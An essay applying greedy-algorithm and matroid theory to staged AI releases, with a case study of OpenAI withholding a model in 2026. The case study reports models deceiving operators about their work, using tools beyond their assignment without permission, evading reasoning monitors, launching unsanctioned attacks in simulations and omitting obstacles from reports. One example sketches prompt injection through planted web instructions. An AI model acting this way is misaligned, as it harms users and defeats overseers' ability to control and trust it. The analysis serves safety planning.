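# When releasing AI capabilities one safe step at a time matches the best overall plan

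## The release problem and the step-by-step rule

Companies that build AI systems have to decide what to release, with which safeguards, and in what order. A release might be a new model or a new ability of an existing one, such as operating a computer without supervision or finding flaws in software. Safeguards include filters on what users may ask, systems that monitor the model's actions, and limits on who gets access. A developer, or a regulator with power over one, can decide one release at a time, approving each if it looks safe given everything already in use. The developer can instead choose the whole set and its order in advance.

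Deciding on releases one at a time is easier than planning them together, and it sounds prudent. Whether it leads to a worse overall result is partly a mathematical question. Combinatorial optimisation, which studies how to choose the best subset of a finite list, has many results on "greedy" methods, which always take the best next step without looking further ahead. Some of these results give conditions under which a greedy method finds the best overall choice. Others guarantee that it comes within a known fraction of the best, or show that it can achieve almost none of the best choice's value. Applying these results to AI releases requires a formal statement of the release problem, but a fairly simple one is enough.

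### Items, benefit and harm

An item is one capability or one safeguard that the developer can deploy or withhold. E stands for the set of all items and S for the set deployed so far. Three quantities describe any S:

- B(S), the benefit of having deployed S;
- H(S), the expected harm, meaning each possible harm weighted by its probability;
- V(S) = B(S) − H(S), the net value.

Safeguards cost money, slow a system down and block some harmless requests, and the model subtracts all of these losses from B. A typical safeguard therefore lowers both B and H, while a typical capability raises both.

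B, H and V are set functions. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a set function as one that assigns a value to every subset of a finite list. The value belongs to the whole subset and need not split into separate contributions from each item. A full table of values therefore needs an entry for each of the 2^n subsets of n items, which is 1,024 entries for ten items and more than a billion for thirty. No developer has such a table or could fill one in.

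A developer can hope to estimate the marginal gain of an item x, which is the change in value from adding x to the set S of items already deployed: V(S + x) − V(S). Bilmes describes the same quantity as the value of an element if you already have the others. Because the gain depends on what is already deployed, an item can have a large marginal gain today and a negative one next year, even if the item itself doesn't change.

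The formula V = B − H also makes the big assumption that benefit and harm can be measured on a single scale. Someone has to decide how many hours of saved work offset a given chance of a serious cyberattack, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the harm. Two of the three safety tests below avoid this problem because they depend only on harm.

### Three meanings of "safe to add now"

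"Admit only what is safe" can mean at least three things. Under the net-benefit test, an item passes if adding it does not lower V. Under the no-added-harm test, it passes if adding it does not raise total harm, H. Under a harm ceiling, it passes if H stays at or below a fixed limit after it is added.

Suppose the deployed set has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 3, for a net value of 7, and the harm ceiling is 5. The developer is considering a feature that lets an assistant send email without asking its user first, which would add 4 to benefit and 1 to harm. The feature passes the net-benefit test because net value would rise from 7 to 10. It fails the no-added-harm test because harm would rise from 3 to 4, though harm would still be under the ceiling.

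| Candidate | Change in B | Change in H | Net-benefit test | No-added-harm test | Harm ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending email unsupervised | +4 | +1 | passes (V = 10) | fails | passes (H = 4) |
| Finding software flaws | +6 | +3 | passes (V = 10) | fails | fails (H = 6) |
| A very cautious filter | −2 | −1 | fails (V = 6) | passes | passes (H = 2) |

Each test has a weakness. The net-benefit test puts no limit on harm as long as benefit grows faster. A hundred items that each add 2 to benefit and 1 to harm would all pass, and they would leave H at 103. A ceiling prevents this, but it does not account for benefit, so an item that does a little damage and no good can pass. Harm from early items also leaves less room under the ceiling for later ones. The no-added-harm test is the strictest. Under it, a developer starting from nothing, with H at zero, could release only items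 that do no harm.

If the deployed set is already under the harm ceiling, any item that passes the no-added-harm test also passes the ceiling test. The net-benefit test has no such relation to either harm test, as the cautious filter shows.

### The rule and what to measure it against

The step-by-step rule turns any of these tests into a procedure:

1. Start from S, the set in use now.
2. Apply the safety test to every item outside S.
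3. If no item passes, stop.
4. Otherwise add the item with the largest marginal gain among those that pass, and return to step 2.

An item that fails in one round is tested again in the next, because S has changed. The rule never removes items from S. If the developer uses only a harm test, the rule keeps adding items like the cautious filter, which pass the test but reduce net value. A developer who relies on a harm test will normally want to use the net-benefit test too.

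The rule is attractive because it requires few evaluations. With twenty items it needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210, whereas there are 1,048,576 subsets. The difference matters more here than in ordinary computing, because each evaluation is a round of safety testing on a real system rather than a little processor time.

The standard of comparison is the best plan, which is the set of capabilities with the highest total value among all the sets the constraints allow. If the order of release also matters, the best plan is an ordered sequence. The plan must respect the same hard limits as the step-by-step rule, such as any legal ceiling on harm, but each release in it doesn't have to be justified at the time it happens.

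An approximation guarantee limits how far a method can fall below the best plan. A guarantee of one half means that the method achieves at least half the best plan's value on every problem in a given class, though typical results may be much better. The most widely known guarantee is 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, which holds for certain problems in which items partly duplicate one another.

In the simplest case, where value is additive, the rule needs no guarantee because it finds the best plan. Suppose three items a, b and c have marginal gains of +3, +2 and −1 whatever else is in place, and the developer starts from nothing with the net-benefit test. The rule adds a, then b, then rejects c and stops at a value of 5. This is the maximum, since the eight possible sets have values of 0 (empty), 3 (a), 2 (b), −1 (c), 5 (a and b), 2 (a and c), 1 (b and c) and 4 (all three). The value of a set is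 the sum of its items' fixed gains, so the best set includes every item with a positive gain and leaves out those with a negative one. The order in which the developer considers the items makes no difference, and unlimited foresight would not improve the result.

Any trouble must therefore come either from constraints on which sets the developer may deploy or from interactions that change the items' benefits or harms. A ceiling on total harm shows how a constraint can cause trouble. Let *a* have benefit 7 and harm 4, let *b* have benefit 4 and harm 2, and replace *c* with an item *d* that has the same benefit and harm as *b*. The gains are now 3, 2 and 2, and they are still additive. With a ceiling of 4, the rule takes *a* first because it has the largest gain. That uses up all the permitted harm, so the developer ends with a value of 3. Deploying *b* and *d* together does the same total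 harm but has a value of 4, which is the best possible. So for additive problems under a harm ceiling, the rule cannot be guaranteed to achieve more than three quarters of the best value. Worse examples are easy to build. If the alternatives to *a* were four small items, each with harm 1 and gain 2.9, the rule would still take *a* and get 3 when 11.6 was available. Under the constraints that mathematicians call matroids, the rule never fails in this way on additive problems.

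### How items change each other's value

Interactions are the other source of trouble. Bilmes uses breakfast as an example. Coffee and tea are substitutes because both wake you up. After a cup of one, the other is worth less, so the pair is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Milk and coffee are complements, worth more together than separately. Lemon and coffee don't affect each other's value, so they are additive, like a, b and c above.

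For longer lists, items are substitutes, or submodular, if their marginal gains never rise as more items are deployed, and complements, or supermodular, if their marginal gains never fall. When items are substitutes, a developer using the net-benefit test can treat a rejection as final, because an item that would lower value today would lower it at least as much after further additions. A rejected complement may pass the test after others are deployed.

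A prerequisite is an item that must be in place before another can be deployed or can work. For example, a washing machine can't wash anything without a water connection. Prerequisites can act as constraints, by ruling out certain deployment orders, or as an extreme form of complement, by leaving an item worthless until its prerequisite is in place. Milk and coffee are a less extreme case, since milk is still a drink without coffee.

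A real list of capabilities can include both substitutes and complements. In Bilmes's example, milk and lemon are additive on their own, but they become substitutes once there is tea, since lemon curdles milk and hardly anyone wants both in the same cup. For someone who already has milk, lemon makes tea more valuable because it adds a choice. The example has only four items, yet its value function is neither submodular nor supermodular. This matters for AI releases because two capabilities can look independent when tested as a pair and then interact once a third is released.

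### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. On September 3 it had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. It planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would hold the model back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in its title.

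Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a real gain. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, citing Jain's interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance. But it did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and it showed "higher levels of deception", trying to hide what it had or had not done during a task. It also used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports Jain as also saying that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence may well explain both the benefit and the harm, since a system that does not give up is more useful but also more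 likely to push past a deliberate barrier.

In the notation above, S is everything OpenAI had in use, x is GPT-6.1 Astra, and x did not pass. It is less clear which test x failed. The word "bar" suggests a fixed limit, like a harm ceiling, while balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour suggests a net-benefit test. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the new model as more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding its task, which is closest to the no-added-harm test. All three tests may have had the same result, in which case OpenAI had no need to choose between them.

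They do not so obviously agree about the release before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newer model did better on most measures. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But GPT-6 Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning, and in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade the monitors. A no-added-harm test applied to each measure separately would probably have stopped this release. OpenAI in effect treated the capability and its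 safeguards as one step, deploying the model together with stronger cyber protections and a monitoring system covering all outside use in which the model operates tools.

Jackson's article also covers two factors that a comparison between GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessors leaves out: how rivals behave and what OpenAI does next. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to models from Anthropic, a competitor, and Jackson expects companies that trail the leaders to have strong incentives to release regardless. OpenAI said it would keep building future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so its decision kept one product off the market but left that line of development open.

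Rejecting x also does nothing to lower H(S), the harm already present in S, and the step-by-step rule has no way to remove an item. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. In simulations, the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, inventing identities to deceive developers and delivering malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to infer what it would do outside one. Robert Kirk of the institute still found the behaviour concerning, because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, less than four weeks earlier, that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor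 at staying within its authorised scope, so the baseline level of harm was also uncertain.

OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions two cheaper ones, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's safety document for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dates from October 26 and includes tests on respecting warnings and not deceiving users, which are close to the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on November 17, seven weeks after the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that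 read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading and the level of challenge to rise over time, and so reads the similar scores as a sign of losing ground. A strict no-added-harm test would also have rejected this model, because it omitted obstacles more often and evaded monitors better. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra would have been and on what OpenAI learned in the interval.

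People who favour deciding on one item at a time would follow the approach OpenAI took in its September decision. They would test each candidate against what is in use, add it if it passes, and avoid untried combinations. Those who would plan the whole argue that the value of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra depends on the monitors, permissions and later models that will be used alongside it, so the developer should first choose the set and the order, then judge each step by where it leads. The middle position is to decide on small bundles, such as a model together with the monitor meant to catch its deceptions. This assumes that most of the important interactions involve only a few items at a time.

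## The case for single steps: conditions under which they reach the best plan

If the step-by-step rule always led to the best plan, OpenAI could have judged GPT-6.1 Astra only against what it already had in use and lost nothing by ignoring later models. Two theorems give exact conditions under which the rule always leads to the best plan. In the first, each item has a fixed value, but the developer may deploy only certain sets of items. In the second, the developer may deploy any set, but the items can change each other's benefit.

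### Matroids

In the first theorem each item has a weight, which is its marginal gain whatever else is in place. A safety rule, such as a harm ceiling, determines which sets the developer may deploy. These allowed sets form a matroid if they meet three conditions:

1. The empty set is allowed.
2. Removing items from an allowed set leaves an allowed set.
3. If I and J are allowed sets and J has more items than I, then some item of J can join I and the result is still allowed.

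The third condition rules out dead ends, in which a developer has a small safe set that nothing can extend even though a larger safe set exists. Edmonds (1971) used an equivalent definition in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm*. In a matroid, if you take any part of the full list and add items from it until no more are allowed, you end up with the same number of items whichever ones you choose.

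The Rado–Edmonds theorem applies to any family of sets that meets the first two conditions. The greedy method keeps adding the heaviest item that still leaves an allowed set. For such a family, it finds an allowed set of maximum total weight for every choice of non-negative weights if and only if the family is a matroid. In *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope*, Schrijver credits Rado (1957) with proving that the method works on matroids, and Gale (1968) and Edmonds (1971) with proving the converse. *A Formal Analysis of Algorithms for Matroids and Greedoids* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and Rimpapa, 2025) formalises the analysis of several matroid algorithms in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.

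The first half of the proof assumes that the family is a matroid. Let s₁, s₂, … be the greedy method's choices from heaviest to lightest, and let t₁, t₂, … be the items of any other allowed set in the same order. Suppose some tₚ is heavier than sₚ, and let p be the first position where this happens. The items t₁, …, tₚ form an allowed set, and so do the greedy method's first p − 1 choices. By the third condition, one of those p items could have been added to those p − 1 choices. It weighs at least as much as tₚ, which is more than sₚ, so the greedy method would have taken it instead of sₚ. This is a contradiction, so no item in the other set is heavier than the greedy choice at the same position. The other set can't have more items either, because the greedy method would then have had another item to add.

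For the converse, suppose the third condition fails. Then there is an allowed set I with k items and a larger allowed set J, and no item of J outside I can be added to I. Give each item of I a weight of k + 2, each remaining item of J a weight of k + 1, and everything else a weight of 0. The greedy method takes all of I, for a total of k(k + 2) = k² + 2k, and can then add only items of weight 0. But J has at least k + 1 items, each weighing at least k + 1, so its total is at least (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1, which exceeds the greedy total by at least 1.

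One practical consequence of the first half of the proof is that stopping early does no damage. The lecture notes *Matroid optimization* (2015) prove that after k steps the greedy method has the best allowed set of k items, for every k. If a regulator freezes all releases after the third, the developer still has the best three items it could have had. Under a long plan, it might have been left with three items that were only worth having because of the fourth.

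The other consequence is that exact weights don't matter, because the greedy method uses only their order. Two developers who rank the items the same way will choose the same set, even if they disagree about how much better one item is than the next. This eases the problem of putting benefit and harm on one scale, but a developer still has to identify the items with positive net value, rank them, and leave out the others.

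If the allowed sets do not form a matroid, the greedy method fails for some weights, but it may well succeed for the developer's actual weights. The matroid condition therefore matters most to someone who must commit to a procedure before knowing what the items will be worth, such as a regulator writing a release rule.

### Limits on numbers and conflicting pairs

Some simple release limits are matroids, including a cap on the number of releases per year, a separate cap for each product category, and nested caps, such as at most three autonomous agents, of which at most one may handle money. If each item adds a fixed amount of harm, the no-added-harm test also produces a matroid, because it allows every combination of the items whose harm is zero or less.

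*Matroid optimization* includes an example about jobs that each take one unit of time and earn a profit only if they meet a deadline. Suppose a safety team can evaluate one item a month, and an item is worthless unless it is released by its deadline. The sets of items that the team can finish on time form a matroid. Let item A be worth 5 and due by the end of month two, and item B be worth 4 and due by the end of month one. The rule accepts A, then B, and the team meets both deadlines by evaluating B first, for a total of 9. A developer that had to release each item as soon as it accepted it would spend month one on A, miss B's deadline and get only 5. So the theorem covers which items to choose, but here it assumes that accepting an item doesn't fix its release date.

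A safety rule may instead forbid certain pairs. Kashiwabara, Okamoto and Uno show in *Matroid representation of clique complexes* that forbidden pairs produce a matroid exactly when the items split into groups, with a conflict between every two items in the same group and none between groups. This is because conflict must be transitive. Suppose *x* conflicts with *y*, and *y* with *z*. If *x* and *z* did not conflict, they would be an allowed pair, and the third condition would require that one of them could join *y*. Neither can, so *x* and *z* must conflict. Several versions of one product meet this requirement if the developer will offer only one of them.

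When different kinds of tool conflict, single steps can miss the best plan. Suppose *a* lets an assistant send email, *b* lets it read any web page, and *c* lets it make payments. A stranger could plant instructions on a web page that tell the assistant to send out private files or transfer money, so the developer forbids combining *b* with either *a* or *c*, but allows *a* and *c* together. If the weights are 2 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 2 for *c*, the rule takes *b* first because it has the highest weight, and then can add nothing, for a total of 3. The best plan is *a* and *c*, with a total of 4. These are the weights from the proof of the converse, with k = 1.

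The loss grows as *b* conflicts with more capabilities. An assistant might also be able to edit files, run code or change a calendar, and each of these could be dangerous when combined with untrusted web pages. If there are n such tools, each of weight 2 and none in conflict with another, the rule still selects *b* for a value of 3, while the best plan is worth 2n. With ten tools, the rule achieves 15 percent of the best value, and this fraction tends to zero as n rises.

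Kashiwabara and colleagues also measure how far a list of forbidden pairs is from being a matroid. Obeying the list is always equivalent to obeying several matroids at once, and they count how many are needed. If k are enough, a result by Jenkyns and by Korte and Hausmann guarantees that the greedy method gets at least 1/k of the best value. The example with email and payments takes two matroids, one for each forbidden pair, so the greedy method gets at least half. With n tools it takes n matroids, and the guarantee falls to 1/n.

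### A ceiling on total harm

Computer scientists call a harm ceiling a knapsack constraint, because it resembles packing items of different sizes into a bag with a fixed capacity. If every item adds the same harm, the ceiling is a cap on the number of items, and the rule finds the best plan. Unequal harms can break the third condition. With a ceiling of 10 and three items whose harms are 10, 1 and 1, the developer can deploy the first alone or the other two together. Neither of the other two can be added to the first, even though together they form a larger allowed set, so the allowed sets do not form a matroid. The earlier example with a ceiling of 4 had the same structure.

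An obvious repair is to rank items by benefit per unit of harm. Suppose a developer relies on the ceiling to control harm and otherwise tries to get as much benefit as possible. One item has harm 1 and benefit 2, and another has harm 10 and benefit 10. The small item offers twice as much benefit per unit of harm, so the developer takes it first. There is then no room for the large one, and the developer ends with a benefit of 2 when 10 was available. (By net value the large item adds nothing, so a developer that also subtracted harm would lose nothing by leaving it out.)

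The failure in this case comes from the ranking. When there are only two items and they don't fit together, the allowed choices form a matroid, so a developer that ranked by benefit alone would have taken the large item and got the best result. Ranking by benefit is no longer reliable once there is a second small item, because the two small items together may be worth more than the large one.

*When is a 0-1 Knapsack a Matroid?* (Cerdeira and Barcia, 1995) gives a fast way to check whether a ceiling produces a matroid. The method goes through the items from most to least harmful and accepts each one that still fits. In the simplest case, the first k items fit and nothing after them does. The allowed sets then form a matroid exactly when the k + 1 least harmful items don't all fit together. If they do fit, there is an allowed set of k + 1 items as well as a set of k items that nothing can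 join, which can't happen in a matroid. For harms of 10, 1 and 1, k is 1 and the two least harmful items fit together, so the allowed sets don't form a matroid. More complicated lists need at most two such checks.

Cerdeira and Barcia also show that it is much harder to check whether the greedy method has found the best set for one particular list of numbers. No fast procedure can do this in every case unless P = NP, an open conjecture that most computer scientists think is false. A developer can therefore check quickly whether the rule is guaranteed to find the best set under its ceiling, but without that guarantee it may not be able to tell whether the set it found is the best one.

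A regulator could also forbid some of the safe combinations so that the remaining ones form a matroid. *Matroidal Approximations of Independence Systems* (2019) contains a knapsack example in which this guarantees two thirds of the best value, compared with one half for the usual greedy method on the full family. The stricter rule can improve the worst case because it removes some of the dead ends, although it may also remove the best plan.

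### Safeguards

Safeguards make other items safer, which no item in the examples so far has done. This breaks the second condition, that removing items from an allowed set leaves an allowed set. Suppose a model has benefit 8 and harm 7, and a monitor reduces the benefit by 1 and prevents 4 of the harm. Under a harm ceiling of 5, the developer may deploy the two together, with a harm of 3, but not the model alone. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra, which it released with stronger cyber protections.

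The Rado–Edmonds theorem does not apply to such a family, because it assumes the second condition. Greedoids, which generalise matroids, do not need that condition but have other requirements. The developer could instead list "model with monitor" and "model without monitor" as two versions of one item and deploy at most one of them. Removing an item would then remove the model and its monitor together, so total harm would not rise. This restores the second condition but not necessarily the third, and it becomes awkward when a single monitor covers many models, as OpenAI's does.

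### Gross substitutes

If the net-benefit test is the only constraint, the rule can fail only if items change each other's benefit or harm. When they change each other's benefit, the exact condition under which the rule still works comes from economics.

*On complete classes of valuated matroids* (Husić, Loho and colleagues, 2021) explains gross substitutes using the example of a buyer. When the price of one good rises, the buyer wants less of it and has more money to spend on the rest, so demand for the other goods should not fall. Formally, a set S is best at given prices if it maximises B(S) minus the total price of S. B has gross substitutes if, whenever some prices rise and none fall, for every set that was best before, some set that is best at the new prices keeps all the items from the old set whose prices did not change.

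*On the Construction of Substitutes* (Balkanski and Paes Leme, 2018) connects gross substitutes to the greedy method. Let p be a list of prices, one for each item. The greedy method starts with an empty set S and keeps adding the item that most increases B(S) minus the total price of S, as long as the increase is positive. It reaches the maximum for every p if and only if B has gross substitutes.

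We can treat each price as the harm that an item adds. B(S) minus the total price then becomes B(S) − H(S), which is V(S), and the greedy method becomes the step-by-step rule with the net-benefit test. So if benefits have gross substitutes and each item adds a fixed amount of harm, the rule finds the best plan whatever those amounts are. Without gross substitutes, the rule fails for some amounts of harm. Prices can also be negative, so the theorem covers a safeguard that prevents a fixed amount of harm regardless of what else is in use. Few real safeguards work that way. For example, a monitor prevents no harm if the model it monitors isn't deployed.

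Several groups of researchers arrived at the gross substitutes condition separately. Kelso and Crawford introduced it in 1982 for markets in indivisible goods. Paes Leme and Wong (2015) report in *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* that Kelso and Crawford showed that when it holds, such a market always has equilibrium prices, at which supply matches demand and each buyer gets a bundle it likes best. Gul and Stacchetti proved a partial converse in 1999. Dress and Terhalle (1995), in *Rewarding Maps*, started from the greedy method and called the functions on which it works "matroidal maps". In 1999 Murota and Shioura defined a kind of concavity for functions on discrete points, and in 2003 Fujishige and Yang showed that for set functions it was the same as gross substitutes. Paes Leme surveys the definitions in *Gross Substitutability* and shows that they are equivalent.

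The name "matroidal" fits because the two theorems are closely related. A matroid's rank function gives the size of the largest allowed set contained in a given set S. Balkanski and Paes Leme prove that rank functions are exactly the gross-substitutes functions that equal 0 on the empty set and have marginal gains of only 0 or 1.

### Three models and two tasks

Husić and colleagues describe a classic example of gross substitutes, Shapley's model of assigning workers to jobs. Each worker does at most one job, each job needs one worker, and the value of a group of workers is the most the company can get by assigning them to jobs.

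AI models can stand in for the workers. Model *x* can do task 1 for a benefit of 6 or task 2 for a benefit of 4. Model *y* can do only task 1, for 5, and *z* can do only task 2, for 3. The harms of *x*, *y* and *z* are 4, 1 and 1, respectively.

| Deployed | Best assignment | B | H | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* | *x* on task 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| *y* | *y* on task 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
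| *z* | *z* on task 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| *x* and *y* | *x* on task 2, *y* on task 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| *x* and *z* | *x* on task 1, *z* on task 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| *y* and *z* | *y* on task 1, *z* on task 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| All three | *x* and *y*, or *x* and *z*, as above | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The rule starts with *y*, which has the largest gain. Adding *x* would then gain nothing, because it brings 4 more benefit and 4 more harm, while adding *z* would gain 2, so the rule adds *z*. Adding *x* would now lower V by 3, so the rule stops at V = 6, the highest value in the table.

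With other harms the rule may start with *x*, and its success then depends on being able to move *x* to a different task. Suppose the harms are 1 for *x*, 1 for *y* and 2 for *z*. The rule adds *x* first and puts it on task 1, for a value of 5. It then adds *y*, moving *x* to task 2, and reaches 7, which is again the best possible value. If the developer had promised to keep *x* on task 1, adding *y* would have gained nothing, so the rule would have added *z* instead and finished with 6. The rule never withdraws a model, but here it can correct an early choice by moving the model to another task.

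Workers can do only one job at a time, but a company can run many copies of a program. Suppose *x* can do both tasks at once, for a total benefit of 10. Raise its harm to 5 and return the harms of *y* and *z* to 1 each. The rule now takes *x*, for a value of 5, and then stops because neither *y* nor *z* improves on what *x* already does. The best plan is to deploy *y* and *z*, for a value of 6. With more tasks, and a specialist for each, the gap can be much wider.

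Benefits are still submodular in this version, since adding another model never makes *y* or *z* more useful, but they no longer satisfy the gross substitutes condition. If the harm of *y* rises from 1 to 4, the value of *y* and *z* together falls from 6 to 3, and the best plan is now *x* alone. The developer would drop *z* only because *y* had become more dangerous. When benefits are submodular but don't satisfy gross substitutes, the rule may not find the best plan, and the remaining guarantees for benefit minus harm are weaker.

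This is a serious limitation for general-purpose models, because much of their appeal is that one system can replace many specialists. That ability is what separates the second version of *x* from the first. The assignment model fits better where something scarce, such as computing power or a licence for a single use, prevents an AI model from doing every task it can do.

### Checking the condition

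*Exchange Properties of M♮-concave Set Functions and Valuated Matroids* (Murota, 2021) gives a test for gross substitutes that uses only small comparisons. B must be submodular, and it must also meet a condition for every set Z already in place and every three further items i, j and k. There are three ways to pair two of the items and leave the third by itself, and each gives a sum such as B(Z + i + j) + B(Z + k). The largest of the three sums must occur at least twice.

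With three models, the only such comparison has Z empty. When *x* does one task at a time, the sums are 12, 14 and 14, so benefits pass. When it does both at once, the sums are 13, 15 and 18, so benefits fail.

Balkanski and Paes Leme count 40 comparisons for five items, and the same formula gives about 149 million for twenty. No developer could establish gross substitutes by testing that many combinations of real systems. It would need a structural reason to expect the property, such as each product doing one task at a time. A reason that holds for each customer separately may not be enough, because Balkanski and Paes Leme note that the sum of two gross-substitutes functions can lack the property. In the second version of *x*, for example, the benefit from each task has gross substitutes because only the best model for that task counts, but the total for the two tasks does not.

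A developer also can't simply combine the two theorems. Suppose *a* and *b* do the same task, with benefits of 2 and 3, and *c* does a different task with a benefit of 2. None of them adds any harm alone, but a safety rule forbids releasing *b* and *c* together. The benefits have gross substitutes and the forbidden pair defines a matroid, so neither the benefits nor the safety rule would make single steps fail alone. But a developer taking single steps releases *b* first, then can't add *c* and gains nothing from *a*. The total benefit is 3, while *a* and *c* together would give 4.

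The gross-substitutes theorem also requires each item to add the same harm whatever else is in place. If harms interact, V as a whole must satisfy the gross-substitutes condition, and it does not for the model and monitor in the previous example. The model alone has a net value of 1 and the monitor alone has −1, but together they are worth 4, which makes them complements. With no harm ceiling, the rule still finds the best plan here, because the model passes the net-benefit test and the monitor passes once the model is in use. But if the model's harm were 9 instead of 7, its net value alone would also be −1. Both items would then fail the test and the rule would add neither, although together they would be worth 2.

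## The case for single steps: guarantees of a fixed fraction of the best plan

In the last section, the benefits were submodular, but the step-by-step rule missed the best plan because a general-purpose model could do two tasks at once. Submodularity can still limit how far the rule falls short of the best plan.

The best-known guarantee needs two more conditions. The developer may deploy at most k items, and V must be monotone, which means that adding an item never lowers it. Net value is often not monotone, because capabilities do harm. But V is monotone when a developer is choosing among safeguards with negligible costs and measures value as harm prevented. A developer that controls harm separately can also maximise benefit, B, which is monotone as long as no item interferes with the others.

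### A limit of k items

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that under these conditions the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best plan's value. For the proof, suppose that deploying nothing has a value of 0. Let O be the best set of at most k items, let Sᵢ be the greedy method's set after i steps, and call V(O) − V(Sᵢ) the shortfall after i steps.

1. V(O) ≤ V(Sᵢ ∪ O), because V is monotone and Sᵢ ∪ O contains everything in O.
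2. Now add the items of O to Sᵢ one at a time. By submodularity, each gains no more than it would if it were the first to join Sᵢ. So V(Sᵢ ∪ O) − V(Sᵢ) is at most the sum of V(Sᵢ + o) − V(Sᵢ) over all items o in O.
3. Together, these two facts mean that the items of O have marginal gains, measured from Sᵢ, that add up to at least the shortfall. There are at most k of them, so at least one has a gain of at least 1/k of the shortfall.
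4. The greedy method takes the item with the largest gain, so it gains at least that much. The shortfall after step i + 1 is therefore at most (1 − 1/k) times the shortfall after step i.
5. The shortfall starts at V(O). After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · V(O), so V(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · V(O).

The guarantee is 100 percent for one item, 75 percent for two, about 70 percent for three and 65 percent for ten. The guarantee never falls as low as 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, because 1 − 1/k is less than e^(−1/k) for any number of items k.

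The set O appears only in the proof, so the developer doesn't need to know the best plan. By the same argument, if the developer continues past k steps, twenty items chosen greedily are worth at least 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, of the best ten. A developer that can't plan well can partly compensate by deploying more items, provided the extra ones do no harm.

When k is 2, the greedy method cannot guarantee more than 75 percent of the best plan's value. Suppose there are eight equally serious hazards and the developer can adopt two of three safeguards. Safeguard *a* covers hazards 1, 2, 3 and 4, *b* covers 5, 6, 7 and 8, and *c* covers 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each covers four hazards, so the greedy method may start with *c*. Either of the others then adds only two more, because *c* already covers half of its hazards. The total is six, while *a* and *b* together cover all eight. The example doesn't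 depend on the three-way tie, since if *c* also covered a trivial ninth hazard, the method would have to start with *c* and the result would hardly change. According to Liu, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies*, the bound is exact for every k.

### Limits on any other method

Nemhauser and Wolsey, and later Vondrák, showed that any method that can learn about V only by evaluating one set after another needs exponentially many evaluations to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best plan's value. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption, because it counts evaluations rather than computing time.

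Feige (1998) studied coverage problems like the one with eight hazards, where the developer already has the full list of which safeguard covers what, so the only difficulty is computing the best choice. Feige showed that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage for every such list. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) cites both results to show that no fast method can improve on the greedy guarantee.

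The first matters more for AI releases, since each evaluation is a round of safety testing. But both are about long lists and worst cases. With 20 items and a limit of 5, there are 15,504 sets of five, and the greedy method needs 90 evaluations. A developer could check all 15,504 with a reliable computer model of its safeguards, but it couldn't test that many combinations on real systems.

### Conflicts between items

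If the constraint is a matroid other than a simple limit on the number of releases, the guarantee falls to one half, as Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey also proved in 1978. Suppose a monitor can run in setting *x*, which catches stolen passwords, or setting *y*, which catches malicious code, but not both. A separate filter, *z*, also catches stolen passwords. Each of the three is worth 1 alone, so the rule may start with *x*. That choice excludes *y*, and *z* now adds nothing, so the developer ends with 1. The best plan, *y* and *z*, is worth 2.

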